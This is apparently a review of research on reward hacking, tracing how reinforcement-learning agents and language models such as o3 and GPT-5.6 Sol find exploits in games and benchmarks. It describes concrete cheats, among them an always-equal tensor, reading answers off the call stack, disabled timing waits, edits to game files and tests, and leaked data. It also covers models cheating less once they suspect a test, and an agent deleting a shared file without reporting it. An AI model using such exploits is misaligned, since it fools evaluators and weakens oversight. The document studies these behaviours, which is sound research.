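| Ms. Pac-Man: at least one of four | 971 | 700 | 24 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: all four | 879 | 25 | 1 |
| CartPole: at least one of two | 965 | 715 | 12 |
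| CartPole: both | 102 | 5 | 0 |

*Average number of episodes out of 1,000.*

The random agent found at least one gate in 24 of its 1,000 episodes, so it would need about 40 episodes on average to find its first. Finding one gate was therefore not hard, but reaching all four in one episode required surviving long enough, and the random agent usually lost quickly. The baseline agent could survive but had no incentive to visit every gate. RELINE's agent could survive and also had that incentive, since one gate was worth as much as 50 dots.

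These numbers measure how often trained agents reached the bugs, not how long they took to first find them. They also depend on a reward that Tufano and colleagues attached to the bugs. RELINE is therefore a reasonable model of how agents find an exploit that brings a reward immediately. The baseline is a better model of how they find a flaw that brings no reward, which they come across only while doing something else.

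The researchers then looked for real slowdowns in SuperTuxKart, a racing game. RELINE found 173 slow spots, the random agent found 90, and the baseline found 33. All of the random agent's spots were near the starting line, some of them far off the track where a human player would be unlikely to go. Random exploration can thus search the area near the start more thoroughly than skilled play does, but it never finds flaws that take skill to reach.

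In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues at the games company Electronic Arts gave a small test level a deliberate flaw, a wall that looked solid but let players walk through it. A scripted agent followed the level's map of walkable routes and went around the wall. Reinforcement-learning agents spread out over the whole level early in training and later settled on the short cut through the wall. They reached half of the maximum reward after 70.8 million frames and 80% after 88.2 million, though the first of them must have walked through the wall earlier.

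The agents in this experiment received a small reward for each move towards a goal and an equal penalty for moving away. This probably drew them to the wall whenever it stood between them and a goal, so their search wasn't purely random either. Bergdahl and colleagues argue that not knowing how people are meant to play helps agents find exploits. The scripted agent missed the short cut because its map marked the wall as solid, but the learning agents didn't start with that assumption.

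### Agents with some outside knowledge

Researchers at OpenAI taught a Minecraft agent to imitate human players before training it with reinforcement learning. They used a small set of recordings with known key presses to train a model to infer a player's actions from video. This model labelled a large collection of online videos with the players' actions, and the agent learned to copy them. Random key presses would almost never complete a long task such as getting a diamond, but starting from human behaviour made such tasks possible.

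One agent learned an exploit that Dharna and colleagues call phantom crafting. When a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory although the player has not made it and cannot use it. The reward program still counted the item, so the agent collected the reward for a crafting table without having a working one. Without a working table, it could not go on to make a wooden pickaxe.

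A version of the agent that had studied only the first few minutes of human games did not settle on this exploit. Players routinely make crafting tables and simple tools in those minutes, so this agent had a much stronger prior for crafting them properly. It went on to make better items, which earned more in total than the exploit. The researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and a comparison of two models is weak evidence. But it fits the idea that outside knowledge speeds up learning of whatever behaviour it favours. On this account, the specialised prior made the intended route so much more likely than it was under the general prior that the agent found the larger rewards instead of settling on the exploit.

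In the NetHack case, the outside knowledge was in the reward, not the agent. The agent registered a success in 40% of its games, on a task where earlier methods had often failed, by exploiting a mould that made monsters look like the Oracle. It had to find, kill and eat a yellow mould, then be next to a monster when it looked like the Oracle. The researchers noticed the trick only when they examined how the agent played.

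This chain is long for an agent that gets no reward from the task until the end, which fits the researchers' guess that the language model's judgments improved the agent's exploration. In a 2021 NetHack competition, by contrast, many agents learned to stay on the early levels and kill monsters for points. Each kill brought a small reward, so ordinary trial and error was enough to find this exploit.

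In *Reward Augmentation in Reinforcement Learning for Testing Distributed Systems* (2024), Borgarelli, Enea and colleagues measured more directly what human hints add to a search. They tested three programs that keep data consistent across several servers. To expose bugs, the agent chose which servers could exchange messages and when to crash or restart one. Bugs are so rare that an agent rewarded only for finding them would mostly act at random. One version therefore got a bonus for reaching new states, and another got a penalty that grew each time it returned to the same state. A third got the bonus plus extra rewards for passing waypoints written by people who knew the system, such as one server becoming the leader.

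Each trial ran for 10,000 episodes or eight hours, whichever ended first. The agent with waypoints found 13 bugs, random testing found 11, the agent with only the bonus found 10, and the agent with penalties found 7. Human hints helped the agent find bugs that the other methods missed, although it found only two more than random testing. The agent with only the bonus reached 16% to 197% more distinct states than random testing on each of the three programs, but found one bug fewer.

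The hints helped most where the target was hard to reach. For one of the programs, Borgarelli and colleagues wanted to explore what happens when one server's committed records are three entries ahead of another's. The methods without hints reached between 102 and 158 distinct states after that point. In a separate test, an agent given only the target as a hint reached 264, and adding one intermediate waypoint, a gap of a single entry between two servers' logs, raised the number to 18,309. On 6 of the 26 targets, however, the agent with waypoints did no better than the best method without them, in some cases probably because the target was easy to reach anyway.

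The bugs in this study were not exploits, since the agent earned nothing for exposing them. But the result shows how much a single relevant fact can shorten a search. The waypoint only marked a state along the way, and the agent still had to learn which actions to take.

### How much of the search was random

A new agent's actions are close to random at the start of training. After the first rewards arrive, it begins to favour some actions over others, so the usual description of these cases, many episodes of random exploration, becomes less accurate with every update. That description remains accurate for the random agents of Tufano and colleagues, which never learned anything.

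| Exploit | What steered the search | Time to discovery in these accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | Opponents who kept improving | About 380 million episodes |
| Q*bert bug | Selection of high-scoring networks | No count; apparently after the first two hours |
| CoastRunners lagoon | Points for every target | No count |
| Evolved radio | Credit for any output signal | No count |
| Aircraft braking | Credit for gentle landings | "Almost immediately" |
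| Wall without collision | Reward for approaching goals | No count; half of maximum reward at 70.8 million frames |
| Phantom crafting | Human video, then rewards for items | No count |
| NetHack hallucination | A language model's judgments of progress | No count |

Luck probably played the largest part in the discovery of the Q*bert bug. Selection favoured networks that could finish the first level, because that earned points, but nothing is known to have rewarded the particular order of moves that triggered the bug until the bug itself began to produce points. Luck mattered least in the lagoon, where each target the boat hit made the next hit more likely. Box surfing falls in between, because the seekers were not rewarded specifically for using boxes but had already learned nearly all the skills they needed through competition.

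Hide-and-seek is the only one of the eight cases with an actual episode count, so it is a poor basis for claiming that agents without prior knowledge generally need hundreds of millions of episodes to find an exploit. The aircraft software needed very few generations, and the random agent in Ms. Pac-Man would have met its first planted bug within dozens of episodes. The time depends on how much of the agent's early behaviour happens to lead towards the exploit, and on whether the steps in between earn any reward.

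Most of the evidence also comes from collections of surprising stories. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 cases from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues present 26 cases, 16 of them previously undocumented. Checking the stories with the people involved makes them more credible, and the range of algorithms and tasks shows that exploits are not limited to one method. But neither collection counts the training runs without exploits, so they can't show how common exploits are. The cases are also not all independent, since some come from the same environment, as the two StarCraft exploits do.

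Because the stories in these collections were chosen for being surprising, they make it hard to judge whether exploits can be predicted. A researcher who foresees an exploit and closes it before training has no surprising story to submit. The collections therefore contain almost only exploits that someone failed to foresee, and they would look much the same whether researchers normally anticipate one exploit in ten or nine in ten. Lehman and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, in which readers who already know the explanation tend to overestimate how easily they would have foreseen the exploit. The mistaken belief about ramp defence is more informative than most of these stories because the researchers reported what they had expected before the agents proved them wrong, although it is only one forecast about one simulator.

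## What language models exploit on the first attempt

Tests of finished language models include a count of the runs without exploits, which the collections of surprising stories lack. A finished model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during a test, so the model can't learn from one run to the next. If it plans an exploit in its first output, the idea must come from its earlier training or from the task instructions.

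### Plans in o3's first output

METR's study of o3 provides the most direct measurement of a first-attempt rate. In its task, Optimize LLM Foundry, the agent has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. The resulting model must closely match a reference model stored on the same machine, so an agent can get an excellent time by copying the reference instead of training. METR ran o3 20 times on the original prompt and 20 times on each of four versions with an added instruction.

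Depending on the prompt, o3 began 70% to 95% of runs with a plan to exploit the scorer. Telling it to solve the task the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs. There were too few runs per prompt to tell which wording works best, since chance could account for much of the difference between 70% and 95%. But the rates for all five prompts are far above the rate for random action, which is practically zero here.

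The plans o3 wrote in its output might not reflect what it was doing, so METR compared them with its hidden reasoning. METR built a classifier to look for reasoning about exploits, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI then shared the hidden reasoning from the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random others. In each case METR examined, the hidden reasoning closely matched what o3 had written openly. When METR asked whether one such plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten, which suggests it could recognize that the plan broke the intent of the task. On some other tasks, however, it reliably defended its exploits.

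The high rate on this task is weak evidence of how common exploits are in general. METR found exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a suite of software tasks. On one task in RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks, every run eventually contained one. METR thinks this gap may be due to the visible scoring code on RE-Bench.

METR also searched the two suites differently, which may have widened the gap. On HCAST, a language model flagged suspicious runs and people reviewed them. On RE-Bench, people inspected unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found exploits. Reading every run revealed many more cases, because many attempted exploits had failed and so had not produced high scores.

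METR used both a language model and a check for high scores to search the same set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods caught the same two exploits, the language model caught two more, and the score check caught one more. Ecologists use the overlap between two surveys to estimate how many animals both missed. If METR's two methods worked independently, the same calculation gives an estimated total of 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 exploits, one more than the five found. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and the real total could well be higher because both methods probably tend to miss the same subtle, low-scoring attempts.

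### What o3 had to know

To replace the equality operator, o3 had to know that Python lets programmers define what "equals" means for a new type of object. It also had to know that PyTorch, a machine-learning library, lets a special type of tensor (an array of numbers) intercept the library's operations. The scorer compared o3's answer with the correct one, so o3 returned a tensor that counted as equal to anything. o3 also gave the tensor the right shape and data type, because the scorer checked those too. The task rewarded speed, and creating this tensor took almost no time.

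Another exploit required knowledge of how programs run. METR asked o3 for a fast program to compute running totals on a graphics processor. The scorer calculated the correct answer before calling o3's function. Python lets a program inspect the call stack, a record of the functions that are currently running. o3's function searched the stack for the scorer's answer and returned it. o3 also interfered with the timing. A graphics processor works in the background while the main program carries on, so an accurate timer has to wait for it to finish, and o3 disabled that wait. The function would do the real calculation only if it found no stored answer.

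An agent without prior knowledge would be unlikely to find either exploit one piece at a time. Searching the call stack gets no reward unless the function also returns what it finds, and a tensor that equals everything fails if its shape is wrong. For such an agent, these exploits resemble the six-action sequence that is rewarded only at the end, but with far more actions to choose from at each step.

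Knowledge of software didn't make every attempt work the first time. In a task on programming-contest problems, o3 replaced the function that judged solutions with one that always reported success. The replacement was an ordinary function, but the scoring program required an asynchronous one, which runs alongside other work. o3 identified the mismatch and rewrote the function, apparently using feedback to debug an exploit it had already thought of.

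In many runs of a task called Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest, o3 wrongly assumed that the answers to the contest questions were available to it and tried to write code to read them. Trial and error in this environment could not have taught o3 to look for answers, because looking was never rewarded there. The expectation must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from text about similar datasets or from earlier training tasks that did contain answers. These attempts could not raise the score, and METR acknowledged that it is unclear whether trying to read nonexistent answers is cheating. It still counted the runs as reward hacking because training might have instilled the behaviour.

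People also attempted METR's tasks, with a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who exploited a task the way the models did. Most of them presumably knew a fair amount about Python and test scripts, so they probably differ from o3 partly in how inclined they are to use exploits. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because human testers have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR has occasionally seen them do. Without those options, more people might use the cleverer exploits.

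### Tests that count exploits at any point

Most other tests record only whether an exploit occurred at any point in a run, so they can't distinguish a model that planned the exploit immediately from one that turned to it after honest attempts failed.

Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), at the research group Palisade, told models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any language model of the time. The models also had access to the files that ran the game, so they could win by, for example, rewriting the file that stored the position or replacing the engine with a dummy. o3 used exploits in 88% of runs and a version of o1-preview in 36%, while Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet never did. These rates are for whole runs, so a model that edited the board before its first move counts the same as one that did so twenty moves into a lost game.

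In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), the game was noughts and crosses against an opponent that played perfectly. The models found several routes around it:

- Most commonly, they edited the file that recorded the state of the game, to remove the opponent's pieces or give themselves an extra turn.
- Less often, they changed the game's rules so that they would win.
- Some models, especially o3-mini, rewrote the opponent's program to make it play badly.
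- When the prompt told them not to lose, models often simply quit the game.

The models targeted all three files involved, so someone who had seen the list of files could have guessed most of these exploits. They require much less software knowledge than searching a call stack. The list of exploits doesn't show when in a run the models thought of them.

*ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong and colleagues (2026), consists of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions fails, so every pass is an exploit, and no judge has to decide which solutions are honest. A pass shows that the agent exploited the tests by the end of the run, but not whether it did so on its first attempt. The agent may have noticed the contradiction when it read the tests, or it may have written an honest program first and seen it fail. As in the chess study, the agent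 cannot succeed honestly, so the pass rate may overstate how often models exploit ordinary tasks.

*EvilGenie* (2025) tests agents on contest programming problems from LiveCodeBench, which a capable model might solve honestly. The agents work in an environment where they could easily write the expected outputs into their programs or edit the tests. The researchers looked for exploits using hidden tests, language-model judges and a check for edits to the test files. They observed explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and other misaligned behaviour by both of these and Google's Gemini CLI. Because hidden tests and edit checks apply to an agent's finished work, they can establish that an exploit occurred but not whether the agent planned it from the start.

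### Exploits hidden in the data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) placed the exploits in the data instead of the scoring code. Each agent had to write a program that predicted a value from 50 measurements. The agent could check its score on a public test set without limit, while the researchers kept a hidden test set to see whether any improvement was real.

In one task, the rows of data come in groups, such as repeated readings from one device, and each row is labelled with its group. The value to predict is

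y = β·x + b + noise

Here x is the list of measurements and β is a set of weights that an honest program can learn. The offset b is the same for every row in a group, but it cannot be inferred from the measurements. An agent can get the offset by looking up the group's average value in the training data, because the same groups appear in the public test set. This fails on the hidden test set, which contains new groups. Another task hides near-copies of the public test rows in the training data. In a third, the labels are random coin flips, so any score reliably above 50% must come from fitting the public answers.

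Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents 180 times each, adding a rule against exploiting leaks, duplicates and similar flaws in half of the runs. Two language models classified an average of 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking.

| Agent | Exploit rate, basic prompt | Exploit rate, added rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
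| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |

*Results from Prasad and colleagues, averaged over both judges.*

The rule lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the change. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the other 79, its rate was 46.8%.

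The rates also depend on what the judges counted. They found exploits in 82.5% of runs on the task with groups but in only 16.3% on the coin-flip task. Agents on the coin-flip task often read the public answers directly and used them to choose between candidate programs, although the instructions allowed them to use those answers only through the scorer. The judges did not count this as reward hacking unless the final solution depended on it, so a definition that included every such case would have given a higher rate.

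This study does not record the first attempt either. The agents repeatedly edited and scored their solutions until their time ran out, and the judges assessed the final solution. An agent may have seen the group labels and immediately thought of the leak, which machine learning practitioners are routinely warned about. Or it may have tried the group average as one idea among many and kept it because the score jumped. The second route is exploration, in which the language model's knowledge only narrows what it tries.

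In runs where both judges found an exploit, six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned their own method at least 88% of the time. They evidently understood what they had found, but may have done so only after seeing the score. Prasad and colleagues' records of each agent's edits and scores could in principle show whether the agent understood the exploit before it saw the score.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the newest models

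In June 2026, a year after the o3 study, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software. METR gives no percentage, but its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the cheating. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

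When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that mattered most, so every run on those tasks must have included an attempt to cheat. Honest work is also most likely to fail on long tasks, and Thaman found a similar pattern in the harder variants of his tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes built an exploit into an early submission to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. This combines prior knowledge with trial and error, because the model needed software knowledge to design the exploit but could learn what the tests contained only from its output. A first-attempt rate would include the exploit because the model planned it before any feedback, even though the high score came only on a later submission. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

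OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also cautions that the cheating rate depends on the wording of the task and of the instructions in the supporting software. The UK's AI Security Institute has also found cheating in all of its own capability evaluations, according to its paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

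A comparison of more recent models appeared in December 2026, when the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests. For its reward-hacking test, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the rest of the range:

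| Models | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures are exploit rates for whole runs, not for first attempts. They are also fairly imprecise. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table mean little, though chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly enough to include acts that require only knowing how to delete a file. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

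### Propensity or knowledge

Differences in knowledge can't easily explain this spread. Gemini 3.8 Flash found a way to cheat in most of its runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, surely knows at least as much about software. If Astra also noticed an opportunity to cheat in at least 62.8% of runs, it must have used no more than about one in 80 of them to end up with a rate of 0.8%. That assumption may be too strong, because a model that can do the work honestly has less reason to look for a shortcut and may never notice one. Even so, Astra would be declining or ignoring nearly all the opportunities that Gemini 3.8 Flash took.

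Comparisons between versions from the same company support the same conclusion. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the rate for Anthropic's models fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. Lost knowledge of file systems is unlikely to explain these drops. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a September overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that models increasingly cheat on tests. Gray Swan's results suggest that this trend doesn't hold for every developer, at least in the scenarios Gray Swan tested.

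A small change in instructions can have a similar effect on a single model. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess against a top program, and left a chess engine where it could use it. The model used the engine in all 20 runs, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output. Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own reasoning. Astra read the definition and did not use the engine in any of five runs. Five runs is a small sample, but if Astra had still been using the engine half the time, the chance of seeing no use in five runs would be only about 3%.

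Astra knew how to use the engine in both versions, so the definition can't have changed its ability to find the exploit. The definition may have removed an ambiguity, since a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. If so, some of the original 20 runs were misunderstandings more than exploits. o3, by contrast, kept planning exploits when METR told it not to cheat. The difference may therefore come from how each model was trained or from how precisely each instruction described what was wrong.

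A low exploit rate in a test may also fail to carry over to other settings. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took an obvious opportunity to cheat in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative. If they hold up, Fable 5.2's cheating rate depends partly on whether the model treats the task as a test, and an ordinary user might see more exploits than a tester does.

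On peralice's wider set of environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%, whereas Gray Swan measured 4.1% for both. So the choice of scenarios affects even the comparison between two models from the same company. Some cheating is also easy to overlook. Fable 5.2 sometimes claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from those in its code, and peralice at first thought the automatic graders had flagged those runs by mistake.

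METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, because this meant that OpenAI's monitoring could catch such behaviour. But METR is concerned that if later models show much less of it, they may have become either better behaved or better at avoiding detection. METR thinks that telling the two apart would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

### Pre-training knowledge and learned habits

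The main limit of all these tests is that they can't distinguish knowledge a model gained in pre-training from habits it acquired in earlier reinforcement learning. Both are stored in the same weights by the time of testing. o3 might produce the same first output, a plan to copy the reference model, either because its pre-training on code lets it infer that copying is faster or because copying a stored answer earned reward in an earlier training task.

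Pre-training could have supplied o3's knowledge of Python's equality operator, but searching for answers that do not exist looks more like a habit. METR thinks its test environments probably resemble the ones in which developers train models to get high scores, so such habits would be likely to show up in its tests. Perhaps pre-training mostly provides the knowledge an exploit requires, while reinforcement learning teaches the model to look for exploits. The comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning fit this idea, but a test of a single finished model can't confirm it.

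A model's first attempt in a test may not be its first at that kind of task. Testers usually don't know what tasks the developer used in training, and some of those tasks may have had scorers with similar flaws. To find out whether earlier training explains an exploit, researchers have to control the training themselves, for example by changing which documents a model is trained on before they test it.

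## What language models exploit only after trial or example

Language models often use an exploit only after an honest attempt has failed, after several rounds of play, or after seeing another agent cheat. In METR's tests, by contrast, o3 planned an exploit in its first output in most runs of one task.

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, recorded both early and late exploits on the same tasks. They gave seven models short Python problems with five tests each, one of which contradicted the instructions. In one problem, a function had to follow the Gregorian rule for leap years, but the fifth test wrongly expected 1900 to be a leap year. An agent could pass that test only by editing the test file or writing code that returned the wrong answer for 1900. Agents could read the tests before running them, so some wrote an exploit before they saw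 any test result.

| Model | Passed the faulty test on the first test run | Cheated by the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.1% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 67.8% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 20.0% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3.3% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

*Share of 180 agents per model, from Ozer and colleagues.*

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash both cheated in nearly every episode, but Sol usually did so before any test had failed and Gemini almost always afterwards. Gemini could surely already write a function that returns a fixed answer, so the failed test probably prompted the cheating rather than supplying the idea. Gemini may even have detected the contradiction at the start and tried an honest solution first. Timing relative to the first test run is therefore better evidence of when a model used an exploit than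 of when it identified one. The instructions also stated that the agent had already failed three times, which may have made early cheating more likely.

### Planted exploits in text games

Roth and colleagues planted the exploits in their text games, so their software can detect each use automatically. Each single-player game contains a file with the answer, a bug in its source code, or both. In Wordle, for example, the bug completes a guess that is too short with letters from the secret word, and in Tower of Hanoi, it lets the player put a larger disk on a smaller one. Two-player games have a file that reveals the opponent's instructions and another that lets the agent insert text into what the opponent sees.

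The software raises a flag when an agent opens the answer file, triggers the bug, reads the opponent's instructions or writes to the opponent's file, so no person or language model has to judge the run. But a flag records only the action, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident.

GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 ten-game series of Wordle with an answer file hidden in the file system. The models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before first opening the file. After a model had opened the file once, it almost always opened it again in later games. Two other models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, never opened it.

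Roth and colleagues take the delay as evidence that the models had to explore, but a model that learned nothing between games could show a similar delay. If it had a one-in-five chance of looking for the file in each game, it would go the first three games without opening the file in about half of its series. The repetition is better evidence of learning, because a model that had used the file remembered where it was and that the answer had worked. In one later game, Gemini recalled its success with a decrypted file and checked whether the same approach still worked.

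Roth and colleagues made games harder by cutting the number of Wordle guesses from six to two, raising the number of disks in Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffling a sliding puzzle more thoroughly. For most models and games, the exploit rate rose with each increase in difficulty. Pressuring the models by telling them that their existence depended on winning barely changed the rate, and Claude and Gemini exploited the games less often under higher pressure.

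A hard task can prompt an exploit before the agent has failed. In one Wordle game with two guesses, a model read the source code, noticed the bug, and found and opened the answer file before making its first guess. The instructions stated the guess limit, so the model could predict that honest play would probably fail.

The exploit rate also depended heavily on the kind of exploit. Across twelve models, the average rate was 34.8% for planted bugs, 17.5% for reading the opponent's instructions, 12.7% for the answer file and 3.8% for writing to the opponent's file. Individual models differed even more. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60.0% of trajectories but wrote to the opponent's file in only 5.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did each in about a third. These figures come from series of three games. The ranking of the four exploits is approximate because the rate for planted bugs is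 based on only 25 series per model and on different games from the other rates.

The researchers wrote the planted bugs for this benchmark, so no model could have known them in advance. But the models could read the source code, and their prior knowledge of programming helped them find a flaw by seeing what a faulty check would allow.

### Exploits in the middle of long runs

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) recorded when agents tried exploits during longer tasks. It selected 456 runs from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks of computer tasks. Each selected run had its task files, agent actions and scoring records available. Three annotators reviewed every run, and the final labels identified exploits in 314 of them (69%).

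That 69% is not a general exploit rate, because the sample includes exploits that people deliberately elicited, and 383 of the 456 trajectories come from checks that one benchmark's maintainers ran on its tasks. The other two benchmarks supplied 31,482 runs to the pool and 62 trajectories with exploits to the sample, so their exploit rate was at least 0.2%, but the sample can't show how much higher it was.

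To compare runs of different lengths, Zheng and colleagues scaled each run from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The median first attempt at an exploit came at 0.60 and the median first success at 0.76, or about the 30th and 38th actions in a run of 50. Agents often began looking around early, but did legitimate work before trying an exploit.

Exploits appear late in runs partly because of how their position is measured. A run tends to end soon after an exploit works, because the agent has little left to do. If an agent listed the files, read an answer and copied it, its exploit would begin two-thirds of the way through a three-action run, even though it had attempted no honest work. The legitimate work before an exploit may also have been preparation that any approach needed, such as installing software. The timing alone doesn't show that agents turned to exploits because honest work had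 failed.

Some details suggest trial and error within a run. In a task with the proof checker Lean, an agent submitted a proof with a setting that switched off the central check. In the same run, it also tried to tamper with stored build files but abandoned the attempt. Of the 314 trajectories with exploits, 80 contained more than one independent exploit. In 43% of cases, the annotators couldn't match the exploit to any weakness on their list. About half of their notes on these cases describe attempts that relied on something in the workspace that the scorer never used. Like o3's search for nonexistent answers, these attempts apparently began with a wrong expectation about how the scoring worked.

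Checking tasks only before agents run can find weaknesses but cannot show whether an agent will use them. The weaknesses were present before the agents began, and an automated review of the task files found 77% to 100% of the exploit routes detectable from those files, depending on the benchmark. But in a task about matching customer records, one agent wrote a matching program from the data it was given, while another found the task's public repository and downloaded the hidden labels, and both received the same reward.

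Checking only the final answer misses the same difference. The file made from the downloaded labels had the right format and passed all ten tests. Zheng and colleagues could tell honest runs from exploits more reliably when the software running the task recorded events throughout the run. On tasks where the files alone couldn't show whether a run was honest, their system reached a verdict in 87.5% of 144 runs, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. A detector given only the task, the agent's transcript and the result was right in 36% of cases.

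### Searching for answers a model expects to find

A model's prior knowledge may suggest that an answer key probably exists, but not where it is. Rogero describes such a case, which Anthropic reported in March 2026 after testing Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require web research. In some runs, the model identified the benchmark, then searched the internet for the answers and tried to decode them. Anthropic documented two successes and sixteen failures across independent runs.

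The model already knew what to look for, but it still had to search for it. The runs were independent, so it could not learn from one failed run to the next. It tried to recover the answers 18 times and succeeded twice, so a tester who counted only successful exploits would miss 16 attempts. Rogero does not report the total number of runs or when the search began in each one, so neither an exploit rate nor a first-attempt rate can be calculated from this case.

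Similar searches succeed more often when the answers are easier to find. Rogero cites a June 2026 report by Cursor, a coding software company, that covers 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. A second model reviewed the runs and judged that in 63% of the successful repairs, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one. A model that can identify a problem as coming from a public project can make a good guess about where to find the fix.

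### Language models in a closed simulator

Çağatan and Zhao's grid puzzles contain no files or scoring code, and the only actions are four moves. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to go round a track and is rewarded each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It can collect that reward repeatedly by stepping off an arrow tile and back on, much as the boat in CoastRunners kept circling through the same targets. In one 50-step episode, GPT-5-mini began moving back and forth between two cells after step 36. Its reasoning a few steps later referred to the oscillation, but it continued. Qwen3-235B-Thinking followed the track and completed laps.

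GPT-5-mini's loop may not count as an exploit. The prompts did not mention a reward, so the model can hardly have chosen the loop because it scored well. Its visible score averaged only 9 points, compared with 24 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. GPT-5-mini seems at least as likely to have misunderstood the puzzle. Misunderstandings can also make a model look safe. In another puzzle, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden score because it mistook an off switch for an item to collect and walked onto it.

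An obvious objection is that the prompts withheld the goal. Çağatan and Zhao left it out because the models might have read about the puzzles and could have recognised the intended behaviour from a description. When they tested the objection by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, the gap between its hidden score and that of Qwen3-235B-Thinking shrank by more than half. They conclude that vague prompts were not the main problem, because a capable model could infer the task from the grid. That seems too strong given how much one sentence helped. They also didn't run this test on GPT-5-mini, the model caught in the loop.

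The training experiments give clearer evidence of exploits, because the algorithm rewarded the models for their visible scores. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four scored very badly, and none showed the gap between visible and hidden scores that appeared later. In Boat Race, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged about −24 on the visible score and −23 on the hidden one. After training, its visible score was about 22 and its hidden score about 0, because it was stepping back and forth on one arrow tile. The largest model had learned to do the same when its training budget ran out.

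According to Çağatan and Zhao, the models found the loop immediately, training reinforced it, and the models never tried a full lap. The researchers rewarded individual steps more precisely, encouraged exploration in the prompt, gave the models a longer memory, and added a training bonus for varied output. None of these changes stopped the models they tested from settling into poor habits. In the puzzle with the hazardous shortcut, the prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but did not prevent it.

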